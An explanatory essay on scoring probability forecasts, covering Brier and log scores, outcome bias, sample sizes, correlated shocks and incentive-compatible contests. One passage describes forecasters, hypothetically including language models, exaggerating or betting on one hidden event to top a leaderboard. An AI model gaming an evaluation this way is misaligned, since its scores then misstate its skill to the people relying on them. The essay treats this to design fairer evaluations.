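# Separating Skill from Luck When Scoring AI Forecasts and Plans

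## What does a forecast score measure, and where does luck enter?

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen as a number between 0 and 1. Meteorologists have long made such forecasts for rain, and contestants in forecasting tournaments now make them for elections, wars and prices. AI systems make them too. For *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on about 7,000 questions drawn from the news. One question was whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff of February 2026.

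An evaluator scores a forecast by comparing it with the outcome once that is known. The score depends on both how well the forecaster estimated the probabilities and which outcome happened to occur. A war, a pandemic or a sudden change of policy can give a careless forecast a better score than a careful one. Separating skill from luck starts with understanding how the score is calculated.

### Scoring a probability

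The most widely used measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Evaluators average these scores over questions. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25 whatever happens.

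Published scores use different scales, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the original score runs from 0 to 2. Some tournaments still use that doubled version. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI models with people on questions still open when they answer, uses a "Brier Index". According to the research group Epoch AI, 100% on this index is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

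The main alternative is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. Lower is again better, but the score has no maximum, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores infinity. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) defends this infinite penalty as realistic in some settings, since a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet. Of the two best-known public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

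Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A scoring rule is strictly proper if no other report does as well. Brier was looking for this property at a time when weather forecasters could often do better by "playing the system", working out which report would score best instead of saying what they expected. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) dates the term "proper" to 1968.

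For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q. By the forecaster's own lights the score will be (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so only an honest report gives the best expected score. The log score is also strictly proper, which follows from the Kullback–Leibler inequality in information theory.

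It is easy to invent a reasonable-looking score that rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) discusses one example, the "naive linear score", which credits forecasters with the probability they gave to what happened. If someone believes a yes-or-no event has a probability of 0.865 and says so, their expected credit is 0.865² + 0.135², or about 0.77. Saying 1 instead raises their expected credit to 0.865.

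The choice of proper score still matters. Turtel and colleagues trained five versions of the same model, each rewarded by a different proper score. On 965 questions kept out of training, the version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, 0.165 against 0.186 for the untrained model, while the version trained on the log score had the smallest gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Since 28.5% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered 0.285 every time would have had a Brier score of 0.204.

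### The part no forecaster can remove

In the formula from the proof, let p now be the true probability, meaning the chance of the event given the information available when the forecaster spoke. The forecaster's average score over the possible outcomes is then p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term measures the forecaster's error. The first term is the same for every forecaster, and Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls it "irreducible randomness". It is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and is zero only when the event is certain to happen or certain not to.

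A scheduled summit between two governments might have a 95% chance of happening in normal circumstances. A shock, such as the outbreak of a war, might have a 10% chance of occurring and would cut the summit's chance to 10%. The true probability of the summit is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865. Forecaster A ignores the shock and says 0.95, while Forecaster B allows for it and says 0.865, the best possible forecast.

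| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens (86.5%) | Brier score if it fails (13.5%) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.1240 |
| B: 0.865 | 0.0182 | 0.7482 | 0.1168 |

B is the better forecaster by an average of 0.0072, the square of A's error of 0.085. Yet A gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is more than six times in seven. If the war comes and the governments cancel the summit, B scores 0.7482, and a reader who saw only that number would take B for a bad forecaster, even though B's forecast was ideal.

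Skill here means a forecaster's expected score, averaged over the ways events could have gone. Luck is the difference between the actual score and the expected one. B's score is 0.63 worse than expected if the event doesn't happen and 0.10 better if it does. MacKay, who calls the luck term "exposure" and the error term "penalty", shows that the exposure of a single Brier score has a standard deviation of |2q − 1| × √(p(1 − p)). Luck therefore affects a forecast's score more the further the forecast is from 0.5, and has no effect at 0.5. For B the standard deviation is 0.25, more than thirty times the gap in skill between A and B.

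The gap is somewhat wider under the log score, because the log score penalizes a given error more when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. A's expected log score is 0.449 and B's is 0.396, so A does about 13% worse, compared with 6% under the Brier score. Luck still affects the score on any one question far more than skill does. B's log score is 0.15 if the event happens and 2.00 if it doesn't.

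### What a "true probability" can be

Nobody observes p. A particular summit is scheduled once, and we see only whether it takes place. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) reviews the main accounts of what the probability of such an event could mean: a frequency in a long run of repeated trials, a physical tendency of the situation, or the odds at which a particular person would bet. Dawid finds all of them unsatisfactory to some degree and denies that objective risks for individual cases exist.

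Dawid keeps the idea that a probability is valid relative to a body of information. Suppose one forecaster knows only which past days were rainy, and another also knows the temperature and the wind. They can give different probabilities of rain tomorrow and both be right. This makes sense even in a deterministic world, where complete information would make every probability 0 or 1, because forecasters never have complete information.

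In the summit example, a forecaster who knew whether the war was coming would say 0.95 or 0.10 accordingly, and would expect a Brier score of 0.0518. B's unavoidable expected score is 0.1168, and more than half of it (0.0650) comes from not knowing about the war. The "irreducible" part of a score is therefore the part that a forecaster with B's information cannot avoid.

Calling B better than A can be meaningful even if p is unobservable, because the proof of propriety relies only on the forecaster's belief. Bröcker and Smith stress that it assumes no "true" distribution. Beliefs can also be tested against data. Dawid's test is to pick out a set of occasions using only what the forecaster knew, such as the Tuesdays that followed two wet days, and check whether the average forecast matches the share of those days on which it rained. Two forecasters who use the same information and pass every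 such test must agree in the long run. Similarly, *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that if two models disagree substantially, data can be used to show that at least one is wrong and to improve it. A and B disagree by 0.085 about events of this type, and a long enough record of similar events would show whether they fail 5% or 13.5% of the time. No record can determine the probability of one particular summit, so for a single event p remains a modelling device.

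### One question or many, foreseeable or not

Suppose A and B now each forecast a hundred events of the same type. If every event has its own independent shock, 13 or 14 of them will fail on average, and much of the luck cancels out. But suppose a single war would disrupt them all. Nine times in ten there is no war, and about 5 events fail. One time in ten there is a war, and about 90 fail. Without a war, the average Brier score will be around 0.048 for A and 0.055 for B. With a war, it will be around 0.813 for A and 0.675 for B. A, the worse forecaster, can therefore expect to get the better score about nine times in ten. More questions of the same kind would only make A more certain to lead when there is no war, because they all depend on the same war.

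*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes how a forecaster could gamble to top a leaderboard. In its example, a forecaster in 2023 answers questions about US politics in 2025, with even odds on who will win the 2024 presidential election. If the forecaster picks one winner and makes every answer fit that guess, it has a 50% chance of an excellent score and a 50% chance of a terrible one. Calibrated forecasts, whose probabilities match how often things happen, have a better expected score but a much lower chance of finishing first. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this gamble, because it only makes honest forecasts the best way to maximize the expected score, and the gambler is trying to finish first. MacKay makes the same complaint about winner-takes-all prizes in football tournaments.

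Shocks also differ in whether forecasters could have anticipated that kind of event. Wars, pandemics and tariff changes have happened before, so a forecaster can estimate how often they occur and include that risk in the forecast, as B does. Sometimes the potential shock is itself a forecasting question. Turtel and colleagues gave their models news up to January 15, 2026 and asked whether the Trump administration would announce the suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1. The same announcement would be an outside shock to a forecast of Indian exports.

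Other shocks are ones nobody would have thought to list. A forecaster can't give each of these its own probability, but can leave room for unlisted causes, for instance by starting from how often scheduled summits fall through for any reason. MacKay mentions Cromwell's rule, the statisticians' maxim that one should never forecast exactly 0 or 1. Following it is the least a forecaster can do to allow for such shocks. An evaluator can fairly fault A for giving no weight to a known type of shock. If nobody could have named the type, the evaluator can fairly object only that A left too little room for unlisted causes, and one surprise is weak evidence of that.

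### Judging by results

Even people who accept all this tend to mark B down when the summit falls through. Psychologists call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result even when the result tells the judge nothing new about the decision's quality. Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated it in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by changing only the result. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chooses a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students read the case twice, well apart in the sequence, once with the man surviving and once with him dying. Their average rating was 0.85 when he lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs, success raised the rating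 by 0.70 on average.

A later experiment in the same paper used money gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. This left no room for private knowledge, which the students may have thought the physician had. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice of an 80% chance of $300 over a sure $200 at an average of 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost.

Baron and Hershey asked eight participants in the first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias. The samples were small. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case. They found larger effects, of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Among participants who said that outcomes should be ignored, the effect was still 0.64 standard deviations.

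Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be legitimate evidence. A judge who cannot see what the decision-maker knew may treat a bad result as a clue, and can also learn something from results about the odds in similar cases. The summit example shows how much an evaluator can learn from one result. Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds on whether A's 0.95 or B's 0.865 is the right probability. Failure is 2.7 times as likely if B is right (0.135 against 0.05), so a failure shifts the odds to 2.7 to 1 in B's favour. A success shifts them to only 1.1 to 1 in A's favour.

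## How many questions does it take to tell skill from luck?

The outcome of a single summit is weak evidence of whether A or B forecasts better. The number of questions an evaluator needs depends on how much the gap between two forecasters' scores varies from question to question.

### The variance of a score difference

Let two forecasters give the probabilities a and b for the same event, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The difference between their Brier scores is

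(a − y)² − (b − y)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2y).

Only y is random. It has mean p and variance p(1 − p), where p is the true probability, so the difference has mean (a − b)(a + b − 2p) and variance 4(a − b)²p(1 − p). If a equals p, the mean becomes −(b − p)², so a perfect forecaster leads on average by the square of the rival's error, as in the summit example.

Suppose p is 0.5 and the rival says 0.6. The perfect forecaster leads by 0.01 per question on average, but the standard deviation of that lead is 0.1, ten times as large. Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by √n. Researchers usually want a test with a 5% risk of finding a difference between equally skilled forecasters and an 80% chance of finding a real difference (the test's "power"). Such a test needs an expected lead about 2.8 times the standard deviation of the average lead, so √n must be about 28 and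 n about 784.

In general, it takes about 7.84 × 4p(1 − p)/d² questions to confirm that a rival's forecast is off by d, where p is the true probability, so halving the error quadruples the number of questions. At p = 0.5, an error of 0.2 takes 196 questions to confirm and an error of 0.05 takes 3,136. A and B differ by 0.085 at a true probability of 0.865, so telling them apart would take about 507 summits, each with its own independent risk of a shock.

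These figures assume that both forecasters answer the same questions, so much of the luck affects both scores and cancels out when they are compared. If A and B forecast separate sets of summits, their average scores would fluctuate independently, and the evaluator would need forecasts for more than 23,000 summits from each.

Simulations give similar results. Bosse (2023), in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, compared a perfect forecaster with noisy ones, using the log score and true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. Even with 100 questions, a test at the 5% level detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. AI evaluations are often not much bigger. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human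 Superforecasters*, tested 12 language models on 334 questions, and the standard errors of their Brier scores were between about 0.010 and 0.014.

A reader of Bosse's article asked whether anyone should care about a difference too small to detect with 100 questions. Such a difference may not matter for a single decision. But a ten-point error, which takes 784 coin-flip questions to confirm, will repeatedly harm an organisation that relies on the forecaster for thousands of decisions.

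### Who wins a large tournament?

Picking the best of several hundred forecasters is harder than comparing two. Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions, ten at each true probability from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. On each question, a contestant with an error of 0.1 reports a probability that is randomly either 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, but never below 0 or above 1. The table gives the chance that the more accurate of two contestants gets the better score.

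| Error of the more accurate contestant | Rival's error 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 87% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | | 77% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.10 | | | 78% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.15 | | | | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.20 | | | | | 76% | 91% |
| 0.25 | | | | | | 73% |

In the results so far, the more accurate contestant usually wins. That changed when Aldous entered 300 contestants at once, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won. Aldous calls this the prediction tournament paradox.

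The variance formula explains most of this. An error of 0.1 worsens a contestant's average score by only 0.01 per question, but it moves the score on a given question by much more in either direction. Suppose every true probability in a tournament is 0.5. A perfect forecaster says 0.5 each time and totals exactly 25 points over 100 questions, whatever the outcomes. A contestant who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random expects 26 points with a standard deviation of about 1, which gives roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Saying 0.3 or 0.7 gives an expected total of 29 with a standard deviation of about 2. In a field of 300, a few contestants will score about three standard deviations below their expected totals, so the winning total will be around 23, better than the perfect forecaster's 25.

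Having many of the best forecasters in a contest also does little to raise the chance that one of them wins, because they all make nearly the same predictions and get nearly the same score. The less accurate contestants err in hundreds of different ways, and somebody's errors will happen to match the outcomes. In most sports an error nearly always hurts the player, but in forecasting, saying 60% when the true probability is 50% helps almost as often as it hurts.

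The result is weaker when nobody is close to perfect. Aldous also tried higher ranges of error, the highest being 0.15 to 0.45. The chance of winning then fell with each step down the ability ranking, but winners still came from further down than most people would guess. The ten best scorers were similarly mixed in ability.

Aldous also warns that the model unrealistically assumes contestants have no general tendency to forecast too high or too low, and that their errors are independent across questions and people. Real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their errors don't cover every possible pattern. If they all overestimate and fewer events happen than expected, the most accurate contestant has a comparatively good chance of winning. We therefore can't use the simulations to estimate how often someone other than the best forecaster wins a real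 tournament, but they show that finishing first among hundreds of contestants on 100 questions can be weak evidence of being the best.

### Do good forecasters stay good?

One direct way to tell skill from luck is to check whether last year's leaders do well again on new questions, because luck on the old ones won't help them. Each year the Good Judgment Project, which won a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them into elite teams. If their results had been mostly luck, they should have fallen back towards the average, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. A companion paper, *The psychology of intelligence analysis*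 (Mellers, Stone et al., 2015), examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events and found individual skill "surprisingly consistent over time".

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) cites two figures from Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*: about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second year, and the correlation between accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65. That correlation covers all the forecasters, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If a year's accuracy is the sum of a lasting part and fresh luck, 0.65 means that the lasting part accounts for about two-thirds of the variance between forecasters, far more than someone who had read only about the paradox would expect.

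The two figures don't quite fit together. If accuracy followed a bell curve with a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% would still be in the top 2% a year later, but 70% were. The bell curve is a rough assumption, but the elite teams probably explain part of the gap, since superforecasters spent the second year working with each other. Mellers and colleagues list "enriched environments" among four explanations of the results, along with cognitive ability, task-specific skills and motivation, and conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

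So the persistence is good evidence against pure luck, but it doesn't show that a season's ranking reliably identifies skilled individuals. Aldous thinks the project's designers trusted tournament results more than the simulations support, and adds that if selection matters less than they assumed, their case for training forecasters becomes stronger. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) still recommend much the same method to organisers with enough resources, which is to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that settle within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. Keeping a group is safer than relying on the winner, because the organiser can pool the group's forecasts and drop the lucky members after another round.

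### What a common shock does to the sample size

All the numbers so far treat questions as independent. When a war or an election moves many outcomes together, each new question partly repeats the old ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of r, the variance of an average over n questions is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be with independent questions. The n questions are therefore worth only

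n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, which statisticians call the effective sample size. With 500 questions and a correlation of just 0.05, it is 500/25.95, or about 19.

| Questions asked | Effective number at r = 0.01 | Effective number at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 17 |
| 500 | 83 | 19 |
| 5,000 | 98 | 20 |

Adding questions soon stops helping, because the effective number of questions cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the average correlation. To reach 784 effective questions, r must be below about 0.0013, however many questions the evaluator asks.

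A tournament on mostly unrelated subjects can still have a correlation of 0.05, because r is an average over all pairs of questions, including strongly correlated pairs within the same subject. Suppose the 500 questions fall into ten topics of 50, with a correlation of 0.5 within each topic and none between topics. The average over all pairs is 0.049, and the effective number of questions is again just under 20, about two for each topic.

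The summits are a more extreme case. If one war would disrupt them all, the correlation between any two summits is 0.56, and a hundred of them provide less information than two independent questions. This is why A could expect to finish ahead of B nine times in ten.

How much a shock distorts a comparison also depends on how the two forecasters disagree. By the variance formula, the covariance between their score differences on two questions is 4 times the difference between their forecasts on the first question, times the difference on the second, times the covariance of the outcomes. The score differences are therefore as correlated as the outcomes if the same forecaster is higher on both questions, and the correlation has the opposite sign if each is higher on one. When the direction of disagreement varies haphazardly across questions, the positive and negative terms roughly cancel, so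 a shock distorts the comparison little. The distortion is greatest when one forecaster always leans the same way, as A does by ignoring the war on every question.

### Betting everything on one hidden event

A contestant can lean the same way on purpose, as in the gamble on the 2024 US election. Paleka and colleagues also give a formal version, in which someone secretly flips a fair coin. Every later flip in a long series then has a 2/3 chance of heads if the secret flip landed heads, and a 1/3 chance if it landed tails. Before any flips are seen, each later flip has an even chance of heads. One forecaster bets that the hidden coin landed heads and always says 2/3. Another bets on tails and always says 1/3, and a calibrated forecaster always says 1/2. Their expected log scores per flip are as follows.

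| Forecast | Hidden coin heads | Hidden coin tails | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Always 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Always 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The calibrated forecaster has the best score on average, but with enough flips it will almost certainly finish second to one of the gamblers. The correlation between two flips is 1/9, so even a million flips are worth no more than nine independent questions.

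People do play this way. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a forecasting contest for 2022, who deliberately chose answers to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than to make each one as accurate as possible. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) describe Andrew Landgraf, the 2017 winner of a contest for statistical models of college basketball. He modelled both the games and what the other entrants were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

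Witkowski and colleagues give an example that needs no hidden event. One forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and another believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster believes has a 20% chance. By reporting 0.95 instead, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, raising their expected chance of winning to 80%.

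It is unclear whether language models gamble like this. Paleka and colleagues doubt that current models answer related questions consistently enough to keep up a single bet. But a leaderboard can produce the same result even if no one gambles on purpose. If developers enter many models with different biases, the model whose bias happens to match the election result ranks first, and its score overstates its skill.

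### More periods, resampled in blocks

Because the gamble succeeds in one period and fails in another, Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods that don't overlap. In the coin example, suppose the organiser flips a new hidden coin for each of ten long series. A gambler must guess at least eight of the ten coins correctly to beat the calibrated forecaster on average. The chance of that is about 5%, down from 50% with one series.

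The forecast date has to change along with the questions. If a model answers questions about both early and late 2025 from the standpoint of September 2024, the unknown result of the same election could affect all of them. Varying the date is difficult. Asking about the real future takes years if each period is to contain its own major events. Testing on past events is faster, but the questions must concern events after the model's training data ends, and Paleka and colleagues show that this window has been shrinking as developers train on more recent data and replace models sooner.

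With data from several periods, the evaluator can also get a more realistic margin of error. A common method, the bootstrap, draws questions at random from the record, with repeats allowed, until it has a new set of the same size. It recalculates the forecasters' scores, repeats this thousands of times and reports how much the result varies. Drawing questions one at a time treats them as independent, so the evaluator can instead draw whole periods, or all the questions that one shock affected, to preserve the dependence between questions.

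Suppose A and B forecast 100 summits a year for ten years, and war breaks out in one of those years. B finishes the decade ahead by 0.0072, which is the true gap in skill. Resampling the 1,000 summits one by one would put B ahead in virtually every draw. Resampling whole years would put B ahead in only about 65% of draws, because the other 35% contain no war year, and A leads in those. The lower figure is the right measure of the evidence, since the case for B depends on a single war. Resampling whole periods is unreliable when a record covers only a few of them, and impossible when it covers only one.

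Evaluators can also reduce the correlation by asking about more varied subjects. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents, built partly for this purpose, that wrote 1,499 questions on subjects from court cases to hurricanes. In 10,000 bootstrap samples of the answers, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first every time and GPT-5 ranked second in 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on which questions the system happened to produce, but weaker evidence that it would hold in other periods, because all the questions covered events between October and December 2025.

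To check for variety, Bosse and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of questions within each topic, and it rated 70% of the pairs as completely different. Questions rated this way can still depend on the same event. Of the 1,499 questions, 121 concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza. One was whether at least ten hostages would be released alive under a negotiated agreement, and another was whether at least 70 aid trucks a day would be collected from the crossings in December. A ceasefire would make both more likely. A single event can also affect questions on different topics. Paleka and colleagues point out that the COVID-19 pandemic would have affected nearly any question of real-world relevance.

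### Awarding the prize by lottery

Contestants may still exaggerate if only first place counts. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for choosing a winner can always make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. There are finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one. They instead award the prize by a lottery in which better forecasts have a higher chance of winning.

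They call the basic version ELF, for Event Lotteries Forecasting. For a single event, the organiser first gives each of the n forecasters a score R between 0 and 1, where higher is better, such as 1 minus the Brier score. Each forecaster's chance of the prize is then

1/n + (1/n) × (own R − average R of the others).

Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with how well they score relative to the others. The chances always add up to 1, and the organiser uses them to draw the winner at random. Forecasters can't influence each other's scores, so they can improve their chances only by raising their own expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

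The forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 and faces a rival reporting 0.9 now has a 50.5% chance of winning the prize by reporting honestly and a 49.4% chance by exaggerating to 0.95. When the prize went to the best score, the same exaggeration raised the forecaster's chance from 20% to 80%.

With several events, ELF averages each forecaster's chances of winning over all of them, which is equivalent to picking one event at random and holding the lottery on that. Forecasters still maximize their chances by reporting honestly, however strongly the events are correlated, so they can no longer gain by betting on a hidden event. More accurate forecasters always have better chances. Witkowski and colleagues show that with two forecasters and one event, under mild conditions, no other method that rewards honest reporting picks the better forecaster more often.

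The drawback is that ELF hardly selects for skill in a large field. No contestant's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so in a tournament with 300 contestants even a perfect forecaster would have at most a 1 in 150 chance, no matter how many questions are asked. The score must also have upper and lower limits, which rules out the log score.

I-ELF, a variant for independent events, is better at finding the most accurate forecaster. The organiser holds a separate ELF lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, breaking ties at random. A small advantage on each event adds up, so the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100% as the number of independent events grows. Ranking forecasters by lotteries won gives a full leaderboard with similar properties.

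However, the lotteries also add a lot of luck. In the earlier example, where one forecaster correctly says 0.5 and a rival says 0.6, comparing total Brier scores identifies the better forecaster 80% of the time after about 71 questions. Under I-ELF, the better forecaster wins each lottery with probability only 0.505, so reaching 80% takes about 7,100 questions. An organiser would accept that only if dishonest forecasts were a serious problem and questions were easy to produce.

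I-ELF also guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe that learning the outcome of one event would not change their forecasts of the others. A common shock breaks this condition. In the hidden-coin example, the gambler who guessed the coin correctly would have the best odds in every lottery, and with enough flips would win the prize, as under ordinary scoring. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no method of choosing a winner can avoid this problem entirely. If all 500 questions are copies of one another and come out the same way, the last 499 add no evidence about who is the better forecaster.

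## Should questions upset by a shock be thrown out?

One war can decide a hundred questions at once, so an evaluator may want to remove them all from the scoring after forecasters have answered them. Forecasting platforms call this annulment.

There is a reasonable case for throwing these questions out. The evaluator wanted to know who understands diplomacy, and the war swamped differences in that understanding. Even B's ideal forecast got a terrible score when the summit fell through. Dropping the war cases also makes the scores less noisy, cutting the standard deviation of B's score on a single summit from 0.25 to 0.16. With the shared effect of the war removed, each summit counts as separate evidence again.

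Throwing out these questions skews the ranking in A's favor. Without a war, summits take place 95% of the time, which is exactly what A forecasts.

| Cases scored | A's expected Brier score | B's expected Brier score | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1240 | 0.1168 | B, by 0.0072 |
| War cases dropped | 0.0475 | 0.0547 | A, by 0.0072 |

B allowed for the risk of war, and annulment removes the only cases in which that helped. Collecting more data strengthens the wrong conclusion, since about 206 summits would be enough to seem to confirm that A is the better forecaster. Forecasters who expect annulment will all say 0.95 and leave out the risk of war.

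Some evaluators might drop only the summits that the war cancelled and keep any that went ahead regardless. That removes two-thirds of the failures and none of the successes. In general, if the evaluator keeps a share k₁ of the cases in which the event happens and a share k₀ of the cases in which it doesn't, the report with the best expected Brier score is

q = k₁p / (k₁p + k₀(1 − p)).

With p = 0.865, k₁ = 1 and k₀ = 1/3, the best report is 0.9505. Reporting p honestly is best only if k₁ and k₀ are equal. In practice they rarely will be, because few people ask for a question to be thrown out when a shock has made their forecast come true.

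Shocks can also drop out of a record without anyone deciding to remove them. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down early in 2025. In 2024, someone could sensibly have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been $0. But a developer who writes test questions afterwards from news reports will find few articles about the company and is unlikely to think of that question. The test then favours models that never predict that a company will fail.

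### The forecaster's dilemma

The public tends to make the opposite selection and judge forecasters only after a disaster. An earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people in 2009, and an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter in a trial over the failure to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this selection is just as damaging, because when only catastrophes count, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters do best by multiplying their probabilities by the same weight and rescaling them to add up to 1. The formula for q above is the yes-or-no case of this result.

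Their simulation has 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and larger random noise. One forecaster knows the signal and makes the best possible forecast. Another knows only the long-run distribution. An "extremist" knows the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast, although the outcomes have a standard deviation of only 1. Over all the outcomes, the average errors of their point forecasts were 0.64, 0.80 and 2.51, in that order. On the highest 5% of outcomes, they were 1.35, 2.04 and 1.16, so the extremist did best. The effect disappears when the signal is strong enough for good forecasters to predict the extremes, which is not the case for wars and financial crises.

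The same thing happened with real economic forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US growth and inflation for each quarter from 1985 to mid-2011. A model whose parameters and volatility could change over time did best over the whole period. When they kept only the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth or the highest inflation, a simpler model with constant volatility beat it on both variables, one quarter and four quarters ahead, under both of the proper scores they used. All four models also seemed to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which is hard to believe.

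### Giving extremes more weight

An evaluator who cares most about extremes can still use a proper score. For a quantity such as growth, Lerch and colleagues recommend scores such as the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Each threshold z is a yes-or-no question with its own Brier score, and the integral adds up these scores with weights w(z). Someone interested in recessions could give all the weight to thresholds of 0.1% growth or less. The weights don't depend on the outcome, so every quarter still counts, and a forecaster who always predicts a recession scores badly in the normal quarters.

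With the weight on the top 5% of the range, the extremist in the simulation scored 0.575 and the best forecaster scored 0.018. In forecasts of growth one quarter ahead, the more flexible model regained its lead over the simple one, by 0.052 to 0.062.

However, these weighted scores get little more evidence out of the same data. If one of two forecast distributions is the true one, the most powerful test between them compares the likelihoods they gave to the data, and the ordinary log score already does almost exactly that. Weighting also can't make up for a record that doesn't yet include an extreme outcome, such as a war. On such a record, a score that covers only the extreme region favours whichever forecaster gave that region the least probability.

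An evaluator can count some yes-or-no questions double, provided the choice comes before the outcomes. A question's settlement date can break this rule if it depends on the outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which could settle early only as a "yes". If Metaculus averaged each forecaster's score only over the days before settlement, a landing would give the early days extra weight, and forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore gives each day remaining after settlement a score of zero and includes it in the average.

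### Forecasting a rare shock at zero

Forecasters can also give a rare shock zero probability, and the penalty for this depends heavily on the scoring rule. In the table, the shock has a true probability of 1%.

| Forecast | Brier: no shock | Brier: shock | Brier: expected | Log: no shock | Log: shock | Log: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
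| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.00998 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.070 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.0099 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 0.056 |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives the shock a probability of 0 does only 0.0001 worse on average than one who gives it the correct probability. Confirming that difference would take about 3,100 independent questions. Under the log score, the forecaster who said 0 receives an infinite penalty if the shock occurs even once, and there is a 63% chance that it will occur at least once in 100 questions.

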